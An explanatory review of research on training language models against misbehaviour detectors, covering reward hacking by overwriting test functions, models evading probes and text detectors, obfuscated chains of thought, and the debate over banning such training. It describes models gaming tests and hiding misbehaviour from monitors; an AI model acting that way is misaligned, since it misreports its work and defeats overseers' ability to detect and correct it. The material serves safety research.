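# Training a Model Against a Misbehaviour Detector: When It Produces Honesty and When It Produces Evasion

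## Detectors, penalties and the ways a model can respond to them

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, an automatic grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring responses more likely. A grader captures only the part of the developer's intention that someone wrote down, so a model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. An obvious countermeasure is to add a detector and take away reward when it flags a response. A detector, often called a "monitor", is any automatic system that scores responses for misbehaviour.

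Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming problems. A response earned 3 points if its code passed every test, plus half a point if the code compiled. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the code, but if a response defined its own function with that name, the grader ran the model's version instead. The model learned to overwrite the tests this way in all ten training runs, without being told to. The researchers then added a detector that caught about half of the cheating responses in a test sample, and deducted 3 points for each flagged response, the same amount it earned for passing, but most runs still ended in cheating.

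Other researchers have run much the same procedure and seen the cheating nearly vanish. Looking at a single training step helps explain how such similar procedures can produce opposite results.

### One step of training

Researchers call the model under training the policy, because mathematically it is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Wong and colleagues updated theirs with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At each step the current policy writes 16 responses to each of 16 problems and the grader scores them all. The algorithm then compares each response with the others written for the same problem:

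advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the next step samples from the changed policy. Another term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. A coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

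Under the rewards above, training can strongly reinforce a cheat that appears only once. Suppose 15 honest attempts at a hard problem all fail and score 0.5, while one response overwrites the tests and scores 3.5. The cheat gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each honest failure about −0.26, so a cheat found by chance dominates the update. If three of the honest attempts had succeeded, they and the cheat would each get about +1.7. The algorithm would reinforce both because the grader gives them the same reward.

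If a detector catches the cheat and subtracts 3 points, the cheat's score falls to 0.5, level with an honest failure. This works well where three honest attempts succeeded: the successes' advantages rise to about +2.1 and the cheat's drops to −0.5. But where every honest attempt failed, all 16 responses now have the same score. GRPO gives zero advantage to every response in a group with identical rewards, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out, so the penalty removes the encouragement to cheat without discouraging it.

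GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns from responses the current model has just written, so a new trick can turn up by chance, score well and become more common. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which instead learns from a fixed set of response pairs, one better and one worse. The model generates nothing during training, so it has little room to explore.

### What a detector can read

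The simplest thing to inspect is the final output, meaning the code or the answer. Wong and colleagues did this with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the policy's text and serves as the detector. Their judge, a much larger Qwen model, received the problem, the response and a general description of reward hacking that left out the specific loophole. It returned a whole-number score from 0 to 10.

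A detector can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before their final answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a coding task with such a detector, where the hack is to write code that passes two revealed tests but fails a third, hidden one. Passing the revealed tests earned 1 point. The detector added 1 point if it judged that the model was not hacking, subtracted 1 if it found hacking, and added half a point if there was no reasoning to check. A model whose reasoning reveals the hack therefore gets a higher score from the detector if it writes no reasoning.

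A detector can also read the model's internal states. As a language model generates text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and is trained on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built probes for a coding agent that could either repair its program or tamper with the tests. The probes reuse numbers the agent has already computed, so a check takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 36 for prompting a language model to read the same work. A probe can also score a response before it is finished.

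Training on one of these surfaces can affect the others. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training against a detector that sees only the outputs can still produce reasoning that conceals bad behaviour.

### How often a detector is wrong

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate (TPR, or "recall") is the share of misbehaving responses that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest responses that it flags. Most detectors give each response a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a response is flagged. Lowering the threshold to catch more misbehaviour also flags more honest responses. The table takes the rates that Wong and colleagues measured for one coding probe at three thresholds and applies them to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 responses, 100 of which are cheats.

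| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Cheats flagged (of 100) | Honest responses flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 13 | 7 |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 51 | 86 |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 88 | 357 |

At the middle threshold, more honest responses than cheats lose reward, and the imbalance is worse early in training, when cheats are rarer. The researchers chose the thresholds on a different dataset, aiming for false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On coding responses, the most lenient threshold had a false positive rate of nearly 40%.

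A third number, the AUC, summarises a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad response a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score good responses higher than bad ones. The probe in the table has an AUC of 0.84 in every row because moving the threshold does not change the ranking. Jiang and colleagues compare only responses to the same programming problem, so a detector cannot raise its AUC by recognising which problems invite cheating. Among their detectors that need no extra pass through the language model, the best combines probes with simple features of the finished files and reaches 0.997.

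All of these figures come from responses collected before anyone trained against the detector. Training then changes the responses.

### Where the detector enters

A developer can use a detector to penalise flagged responses, screen them out of training, evaluate the finished model, or alert a human. Only penalising and screening make the detector's output part of the training signal.

A penalty is subtracted from the model's reward. Jiang and colleagues train on R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the penalty weight. Wong and colleagues mostly apply a fixed penalty to any response whose detector score is above the threshold.

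Screening means dropping flagged responses. In Wong and colleagues' version, a flagged response is left out of the group's mean and standard deviation and contributes nothing to the policy update. A screened cheat therefore doesn't push the policy towards or away from cheating, whereas a penalised cheat whose reward falls below the group average pushes it away. Both methods can select for cheats that the detector misses, because those cheats keep their full reward.

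A developer can instead save the detector for checking finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, compares the two approaches in an idealised case. Suppose that one training attempt in ten yields an aligned model (roughly, one with the goals its developers intended), and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 attempts, 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones pass. A developer who discards each model that fails and starts afresh until one passes therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time. Now suppose the developer trains with a penalty for failing the test, and every misaligned model that fails is only a small adjustment away from a misaligned model that passes. Training then makes that adjustment without correcting the misalignment, so the chance of getting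 an aligned model is 10%, the same as with no test.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. The 10% is a guess, and the post more or less presents it as one. It assumes that evading the test is easy, which is the point in dispute. The advantage of testing at the end is also limited. One commenter objected that ideas for aligning a model probably succeed or fail together, so a new attempt is less independent of earlier ones than the example assumes. Developers also use the results of earlier tests to choose what to try next, which reintroduces some selection for passing the test. If only 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a pass would raise the probability that a model is aligned to about 2%.

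Alerting a human is the mildest use of a detector, provided the human only investigates. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, point out that the people alerted may also label responses for training. The detector's output then affects the reward through their labels. In their scheme, an undetected lie earns a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so the model still gets the most reward by lying without being detected.

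### What a penalty can produce

The desired result is honest completion, in which the policy attempts the task as intended, whether or not it succeeds. Jiang and colleagues came close to this. Without a penalty, 82–91% of their agent's passing solutions were cheats. With λ at 2 or 10, the probe penalty cut that to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. Attempts that were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests rose from 3–6% to only 16–17%, so honest solutions were not always correct.

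A penalty that is too small barely reduces cheating. At λ = 0.5, the cheating share was 81% with the same probe, compared with 82% when training without any penalty. A cheat that passes the tests still earns about half a point when caught, while an honest failure earns nothing, so the policy can benefit from cheating without evading the probe. Wong and colleagues found the same with light or infrequent penalties. Their model learned the hack despite them, without first learning to evade the detector.

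Evasion is misbehaviour that persists in a form the detector scores as acceptable. In one example, Jiang and colleagues replaced the probe with a crude text detector based on word frequencies, at λ = 10. The detector's AUC on the policy's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, so it now rated honest work as more suspicious than cheating. Cheats rose back to 46% of passing solutions. A held-out detector, which was not used in that run's training, still flagged 96% of those cheats.

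When the detector is a probe, the policy can evade it in two ways. In semantic evasion, the policy shifts towards text that the detector already misjudged before training. In representation evasion, the policy's internal states change so that the probe no longer fires on the same kind of text. Wong and colleagues distinguish the two by running the trained model's responses through the original model. If the probe fires on the original model's internal states but not on the trained model's, the states have changed. In their probe-penalty runs, semantic evasion came first, and the internal states shifted only once cheating was already common.

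A penalty can also wreck the model. Wong and colleagues saw 12 of their 670 training runs collapse into useless responses, such as blank space, garbled text or a one-line program that ignores the problem. Two of the 12 happened under a reward that gave partial credit, and the researchers blame the reward design for those. False positives explain the rest. An honest attempt that compiles, fails the tests and gets wrongly flagged scores 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, while an empty response that the detector ignores scores 0. If the detector penalises most of the responses in a group, the empty one scores higher than they do and training reinforces it. The risk was greatest when the penalty was large and proportional to the detector's score, so that almost every response lost something, and 40% of those runs collapsed. Wong and colleagues count collapse as a kind of evasion, which is fair, though in practice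 it differs because a developer will notice that the model has stopped writing working code.

Honest completion and successful evasion are much harder to tell apart from the training curves, because in both cases reward stays high and the detector flags little. Cundy and Gleave found that GRPO with a lie detector could produce policies that deceived in over 85% of responses, but that it produced honest policies when the detector's true positive rate or the KL penalty was high enough. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never use this kind of training on a real model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours more openness to such training, while granting that it also optimises in part for hidden misbehaviour. Both positions depend on the empirical question of what makes a model respond to the penalty by working honestly,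 hiding its cheating, continuing to cheat openly or breaking down.

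## The case for never training against a detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued against such training in 2022, in item 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Interpretability is the developer's ability to work out what is going on inside the model.

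Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in March 2025. Suppose a model produces an output X by a method M, which includes its chain of thought and internal states, and the developer uses a detector T to analyse M. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on X, never on M or T, because T is how the developer finds out that the model is misbehaving. He expects a model trained on T to learn to defeat it, and the developer would then be unable to detect misbehaviour in the cases that matter most.

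Yudkowsky describes the training pressure as having mixed effects, some of which the developer wants. Mowshowitz thinks the harmful effects outweigh the useful ones. His rule is also less strict than people often assume. It allows a penalty from a judge that reads only finished code, like the one Wong and colleagues used, because that counts as training on X.

Neither author sets the argument out step by step, but it seems to need five premises:

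1. A penalty removes only the misbehaviour that the detector catches.
2. Misbehaviour that the detector misses is within the model's reach.
3. The developer needs the detector to find out whether training worked.
4. Once training has spoiled the detector, nothing else can do its job.
5. Developers under commercial pressure will misjudge any exception.

If a penalty removes only the misbehaviour a detector catches, and the model can readily learn misbehaviour it misses, training will tend to produce evasion. A developer could accept this if another check would reveal the evasion, so the argument also depends on the detector being necessary and irreplaceable. Even then, the argument would rule out only most training against a detector. Ruling out all of it also requires the claim about developers' judgement.

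### What a penalty does to the cheating it misses

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* restates the argument for the ban in terms of natural selection. Developers remove the bad behaviours that interpretability tools detect, further training for capabilities creates new ones, and after many rounds the bad behaviours that remain are those the tools can't detect.

This describes the rewards accurately, since missed cheats keep theirs in full. But all of a model's responses come from the same weights, so an update against a flagged cheat also changes the probability of similar cheats that the detector missed, and of honest attempts. An animal that escapes a predator, by contrast, doesn't change when its neighbour gets eaten. The effect spreads further in some experiments than in others. Cheating survived Wong and colleagues' penalty in most runs, but nearly vanished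 under Jiang and colleagues' probe penalty.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda gives a reason for the variation. Nanda co-authored the Wong paper and leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, generally finds whichever solution is easiest to learn. The detector therefore has to be very robust if beating it is the only way to do well on a task. If the model could also do well honestly, beating the detector only has to be harder to learn than doing the task honestly, which Nanda calls a much lower bar.

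Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees that the practice deserves its bad name, but argues that human brains do something like it safely. On his account, the brain learns beliefs from errors in predicting sensory input, and learns desires from rewards that depend on what those beliefs are about. The reward responds to the beliefs without updating them, so it can't teach the brain to disguise them. A language model lacks this separation, because the same weights produce the reasoning and receive the update, and nobody has a reliable way to split them into a part for beliefs and a part for desires.

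Both a theoretical argument and some evidence support the claim that undetected misbehaviour is within reach. *Deep Deceptiveness* argues that an AI deceives its developers because deception would in fact advance its objectives, and a general problem-solver is good at exploiting such facts, rather than because its thoughts have some deceptive property. Even if the developers have trained against every hint of deceptiveness, the general skills that remain can still combine into a deceptive plan in which no single step looks deceptive. The argument concerns a capable system whose objectives conflict with its developers', and it gives little indication of how soon training would find such a plan in a weaker model.

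The best-known evidence comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). The paper found that a model trained against a detector that read its chain of thought could keep cheating without making this obvious in its reasoning.

Later measurements seemed more reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities. They gave models instructions about the chain of thought itself, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while reasoning. Success rates across more than 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most below 10%. The same models succeeded 38–69% of the time when the instruction applied to the final answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time on chains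 of 10,000 characters. The study found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI titled its announcement *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

By November, OpenAI was less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Better base models and some architectural changes also improve what a model can do without written reasoning. The paper calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

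A more basic problem with taking comfort from low scores is that they only show that a model can't disguise its reasoning when asked. A penalty can teach evasion without that skill, because if some cheating responses happen to come with innocent-looking reasoning, training reinforces them. Jiang and colleagues' agent got past the word-frequency detector without being instructed to.

### Whether another check can take the detector's place

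How much a developer loses by spoiling a detector depends on how much it relies on that detector. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments it makes about a model's risks, and has relied on the chain of thought for monitoring. Developers have so far relied less on detectors that read internal states. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety reports as experimental, with none of the conclusions depending on it. If he is right, a developer who spoils one of these detectors mainly loses the chance to use it for auditing in the future.

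Nanda's main objection to the ban is that it holds one kind of training to a standard that nobody applies to the others. All training optimises for some proxy for good behaviour. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its chain of thought, and hardly anyone trains on its internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow one and forbid another, since whether each should be allowed depends on facts that nobody has established. Internal states might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training. He defends research on the method but doesn't recommend it for frontier models, where he says he doesn't know whether it would do more good than harm.

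Bronson Schoen replied in a comment that the difference is principled, because what matters is having a held-out detector. A developer who trains against bad behaviour can still examine the chain of thought that led to it, and then the model's internal states. If the developer trains against the internal states and stops seeing bad behaviour, the training may simply have produced disguised internal states, and there is nothing further upstream to check.

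Schoen's answer explains why a developer might treat internals more cautiously than outputs. Nanda responded that this reasoning is weaker if "internals" covers many tools that fail separately. If simple linear probes fail, more complex probes may still work. If all probes fail, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, might still work. A probe for one concept could also fail while probes for others keep working. Nanda offers these as possibilities and concedes that it may all be "super fragile".

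The two sides come closest to a testable disagreement over retraining the probe. Nanda is fairly relaxed about training against a frozen probe, because the developer can probably fit a new one to the finished model. He worries much more about refitting the probe every hundred steps and continuing to train against it, which seems likely to produce a model that no probe can read. He adds that, unfortunately, refitting would probably make the method work better. A commenter objected that if a new probe could follow the model's first shift in representation, another could probably follow the next, so each refit carries roughly the same risk as the first. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts far more pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe, and that it eventually would. Neither had data, and Nanda lists the frozen case among the things he doesn't know.

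The claim that nothing can replace a spoiled detector is much stronger for detectors that read the chain of thought than for those that read internal states. Using a stronger judge or rewording its instructions doesn't change the text it reads, and if the relevant reasoning no longer appears in that text, no judge will find it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agrees with Nanda that training on outputs is also optimisation against a proxy, but draws the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of outputs as the reward, is a uniquely terrible way to align a model, because it fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to notice. Extending the ban to every detector, including a judge that only reads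 code, would require accepting this argument.

Wentworth's position is consistent, but it would rule out most of what developers now do to make models behave. The post responds that models trained this way are mostly helpful and honest, though it grants that they also oversell incomplete work, play down problems and cheat on tasks. Those exceptions fit Wentworth's account rather well, since overselling incomplete work is bad behaviour that looks good. But people did notice it, and he would expect noticing it to become harder.

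Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, draws a narrower red line. He accepts training on some proxies if the developer keeps others out of training and trains on nothing remotely similar to them. Under this rule a developer could penalise outputs and keep the chain of thought for checking, or even penalise what a probe flags if some quite different check remained. Kokotajlo has also warned against mixing feedback on reasoning with feedback on results. He thinks feedback on the reasoning process alone is probably fairly safe, but it amounts to imitating a teacher and won't give the best scores. Feedback on results alone produces plenty of reward hacking, but the developer can at least see it in the chain of thought.

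Much then depends on what "similar" means. Two detectors might share blind spots from the start, or they might make different errors and still both get worse when a developer trains against one of them. A judge that reads reasoning and a probe that reads activations work very differently, but training against one could still make the other less reliable. Kokotajlo's line replaces a flat prohibition with a rule that requires the developer to measure similarity.

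*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* suggests a simpler fallback. A company that trains a model on interpretability techniques should run its evaluations on the version from before that training, trust the new version no more than the old one, and publish the old one on the same terms as the new one. The company then still has a model on which the tools work, but evaluating it can't reveal anything that the later training introduced.

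### Whether abstaining keeps the detector working

The ban assumes that a detector left out of training will still work afterwards. That may not hold, because in ordinary reinforcement learning the update changes the probability of everything the model wrote, including the reasoning before the answer, even if the grader reads only the final answer.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested the effect of training on a wrong reward without training against a detector. For each task, they trained two versions of three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. The control version got the true reward, which matched the stated aim, while the other got a misspecified reward that rewarded something else.

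The first task was to answer within a word limit, and the misspecified reward was given only for exceeding it. In the second, the model scored two responses that people had rated equally good, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude, and the two scores had to add up to 1. The true reward was highest for an even split, and the misspecified reward was highest for a 0.9 to 0.1 split in Gemini's favour. The third task was programming, with ten tests per problem. The true reward required passing all ten, while the misspecified reward required passing at least one and failing at least one. A response counted as a hack if its misspecified reward was higher than its true reward.

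Training used an algorithm closely related to GRPO and ran for 120 to 800 steps depending on the task, with three random seeds each. Afterwards a separate language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the stated aim, the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the answer, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing that aim. On average it flagged 18% of the hacking responses.

Yan and Hewitt also wanted to penalise a monitor that flags everything, so their main score combines hits and false alarms:

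score = adjusted TPR × √(TNR on the hack-rewarded model × TNR on the control model)

TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of responses that the monitor correctly doesn't flag. It is calculated over all of the control model's responses, but only over the hack-rewarded model's responses that aren't hacks. The adjustment removes the penalty for missing hacks that would have happened even with correct training. On the programming task, gpt-oss-20b hacked 67% of the time after misspecified training and 15% after correct training, so about 78% of its hacks were attributable to the bad reward, and a monitor that caught 78% would get the full detection score. A perfect monitor scores 1, and the average was 0.13. The table gives the range across the three models.

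| Task | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging two responses | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Programming | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

The chains of thought explain the low scores. On the word-limit task, models wrote answers up to three times too long while reasoning mainly about staying within the limit. The judging models rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. On the programming task, results varied widely between seeds. Some models drafted the faulty solution in their reasoning, where the monitor could check it. In other runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

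Replacing the monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna raised the score by only 0.09 on average. It produced no extra detections on the judging task, because the text contained so little to find. The conflict between the reward and the prompt did not fully explain the problem either. When the researchers deleted the word limit from the prompt, the average score on that task moved from 0.21 to 0.19. One model did become easier to monitor, because it listed more topics to cover and the monitor took this as a sign of a long answer.

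Yan and Hewitt then tried to repair the damage without specifying the hack themselves. They stored responses and their rewards during a first training run, picked the five prompts on which rewards varied most, and had a language model propose eight descriptions of what the reward seemed to favour. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward. In a second run, half of the responses to each prompt came from a model that was given this description, and the researchers trained the model to produce rewarded responses, including the reasoning, without it. This was meant to make the model write down what was being rewarded.

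This raised the share of hacks flagged from 18% to 85%, and the average score from 0.13 to 0.37. The models now wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution". They still hacked at an average rate of 79%, down from 87%. False alarms also increased. Some were arguably correct, because a programming model that tried to hack but failed every test counted as not hacking. Others were errors. On the judging task, the inferred description of the *true* reward included an instruction to aim for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged correctly trained models for reasoning that way.

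The main lesson for the ban is that a detector can be nearly useless even if no one has trained against it, so a clean training history isn't evidence that the chain of thought is informative. But none of these runs included a penalty, so they can't show that penalties are harmless, or even that they are no worse than abstaining. Someone who supports the ban can accept all of these results and still argue that abstaining is necessary but not sufficient.

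The experiment has other limits. Its title refers to degradation, but monitorability stayed low while hacking increased, which is a weaker result than a measured fall from a good starting point. The misspecified rewards were also extreme, since they gave no credit for an answer within the word limit or a fully correct program, whereas most flawed graders also reward honest work. These hacks also need hardly any reasoning, because a model can write too many words without planning to. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that the most dangerous kinds of subversion would take long chains of reasoning, which current models seem unable to do without writing them down. Monitoring might work better in those cases, but Yan and Hewitt's tasks don't test them.

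Taken literally, Mowshowitz's rule forbids their remedy, which trains the model on reasoning text and therefore on M. The remedy also made the reasoning more revealing, so a strict ban would rule out helpful training as well as harmful training. In practice, though, a developer who reads that "the reward function favors the response authored by Gemini" might do better to fix the reward.

### What developers say and do

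OpenAI's policy of hiding the chain of thought from graders goes back to 2024. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* quotes two of the company's statements from that year. In one, OpenAI said it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor it for signs of manipulation. The other comes from a December 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules. There, OpenAI said it avoids direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and the automated judge that scored the answers did not see the reasoning.

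The policy doesn't cover an earlier stage of the same method, in which the model learns to imitate chains of thought that cite the safety rules. Schoen counts this as optimising the chain of thought, and complains that OpenAI did it without measuring whether it caused obfuscation. He gives it as an example of what he calls an inverted burden of proof, where companies assume that a method doesn't cause obfuscation unless someone has already shown that it does. His other example is Anthropic, which at first did optimise against its models' reasoning. He expects that if a detector that reads internal states ever seems to solve reward hacking, companies will use it by default, whether or not they have a held-out detector they trust.

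Nanda thinks this worry is manageable because obfuscation is easy to demonstrate, and he would readily assign the project to a junior researcher. But he adds that critics would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose, or that the tool it breaks was useful. That leaves the burden roughly where Schoen said it was. Outsiders can run such experiments on open models, but not on the private training run where the answer matters. Nanda was also less worried because he thought changing a frontier company's training software would be a "massive pain". Commenters disputed that too, and one estimated the work at a few days. He conceded that merely adding a probe's score to the reward would be only fairly annoying.

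So far, the documented failures have come more from mistakes than from misjudged exceptions. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, lists three at Anthropic. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have clearly prioritised keeping the model's reasoning away from graders. A technical error exposed a very small number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought to graders, mostly near the end of training. Another error, which went unnoticed for much longer, exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk reports don't rely heavily on reading the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority.

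OpenAI had a similar accident, which Micah Carroll and colleagues disclosed in 2026. Language models grading some of its recent training runs had been able to read the chain of thought. They found this after building a system to scan for such exposure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of the responses. The company concluded that the exposure probably did little harm, because seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores and the models' monitorability stayed about constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on monitorability.

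OpenAI shared a draft with outsiders, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the conclusion. The reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare events. If one affected response in a thousand mentioned a misaligned goal, such as seeking power, and the grader penalized only those responses, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, but OpenAI's published evidence can't rule it out. Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one may contain more training than most experiments on obfuscation. OpenAI ran tests in which, with one exception, more samples were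 under pressure than in the released models. It saw no substantial change, but the tests didn't measure whether the model had stopped mentioning such goals.

In the same review, Redwood warns against focusing too much on keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning, and training pressure on outputs can spill over into the chain of thought. Redwood considers it very plausible that both matter more than the small accidental exposure of reasoning to graders. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood similarly guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because they don't sharply separate thinking from answering, so pressure on the answers also affects the reasoning.

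By late 2026, OpenAI was proposing to document and measure these risks as well as avoid them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Yan and Hewitt's results suggest why evaluation during training is needed even when graders never see the reasoning.

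These accidents support the suspicion that developers would handle exceptions badly, since two leading companies failed to follow the simple version of the rule. They also mean that a ban needs checking as much as a conditional permission does. The checking seems to take little effort by comparison. Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random examples of what the grader receives would probably have revealed the 8% exposure. A developer could also alter only the reasoning in a sample of responses and see whether the grader's scores change.

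## When honest work pays better than cheating

Nanda's condition for training against a detector is that evading it must be harder to learn than doing the task honestly. How hard a strategy is to learn depends partly on how much reward it gets. A developer can calculate the average reward for honest work, open cheating and disguised cheating, and see which is highest.

### The cost inequality

Suppose that passing the grader earns R, and that an honest attempt passes with probability s, the solve rate. Every flag costs λ. The detector flags a share t of open cheats (its true positive rate) and a share f of honest attempts (its false positive rate). The policy might also learn a disguised cheat, which the detector flags at a lower rate t′ and which costs c in lost reward or effort. If every cheat passes the grader, the average rewards are:

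- honest work: sR − fλ
- open cheating: R − tλ
- evasive cheating: R − t′λ − c

Honest work beats open cheating when sR − fλ > R − tλ. Moving the λ terms to one side and the R terms to the other gives

λ(t − f) > (1 − s)R

The same steps for evasive cheating give

λ(t′ − f) + c > (1 − s)R

Honest work has the highest average reward only if both conditions hold. The right-hand side, which is the same in both, is the extra reward from cheating before any penalties. Honest attempts fail a fraction 1 − s of the time, and cheating earns the reward R in those cases too. On the left, λ(t − f) is how much larger the average penalty is for cheating than for honest work, which is sometimes flagged by mistake.

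If a detector flags cheats no more often than honest work, t − f is zero or negative and no penalty is large enough. The second condition can fail in a worse way if the policy finds responses that the detector already misjudges, because t′ can then fall far below t. If t′ falls below f, the term λ(t′ − f) becomes negative. Raising the penalty then makes the disguised cheat more attractive relative to honest work, and c is the only term favouring honest work.

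In practice c, the reward a model loses by disguising a cheat, may be small. A disguise lowers reward if it makes the cheat pass less often, or if the developer penalises something the disguise needs, such as extra length. But the training algorithm doesn't penalise effort itself. The agent that got past Jiang and colleagues' word-frequency detector changed its wording without losing any reward.

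### A worked example

Wong and colleagues use this kind of comparison to explain one of their results. They trained Qwen3-4B, with no chain of thought, for 400 steps on 992 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. They repeated each set-up ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. They counted a response as a cheat only if it passed its own version of the tests and would have failed the real ones. They counted a run as cheating if cheats outnumbered correct responses or the model collapsed.

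To separate a detector's accuracy from its exploitable weaknesses, they simulated one by taking the true label of each response and flipping a random 10% of the labels. Because the errors have no pattern, a model can't lower the detection rate by disguising its cheating, so only the first condition matters. They give the expected reward with this detector as 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem.

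Both figures follow from the rewards, which are 3.0 for passing, 0.5 for code that compiles and −3.0 for a flag. The detector catches 90% of cheats, so a cheat earns

3.0 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

When cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of its problems. If every honest attempt compiles and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them, honest work earns

0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

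The right figure is 1.25, because randomly flipped labels lead to penalties on failed honest attempts as well as correct ones. The paper's description is loose, since it mentions penalties on the 10% of *correct* attempts that the detector flags. Penalising only those would give about 1.45.

The result depends heavily on the 35% solve rate. Before training, the model solved 20% of these problems, and at that rate honest work earns 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, the same as cheating. If the model had found the cheat in its first few steps, both would have earned the same average reward. Honest work earned more because the model improved at programming before it discovered how to cheat.

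A general rule follows, although Wong and colleagues don't state it. Let the penalty equal the reward for passing, and let the detector be right with probability a on cheats and honest attempts alike. Then t = a and f = 1 − a, and the first condition becomes 2a − 1 > 1 − s, or

a > 1 − s/2

The detector must be more than 90% accurate at a solve rate of 20%, 82.5% at 35%, and 75.5% at 49%. Each ten-point rise in the solve rate lowers the required accuracy by five points.

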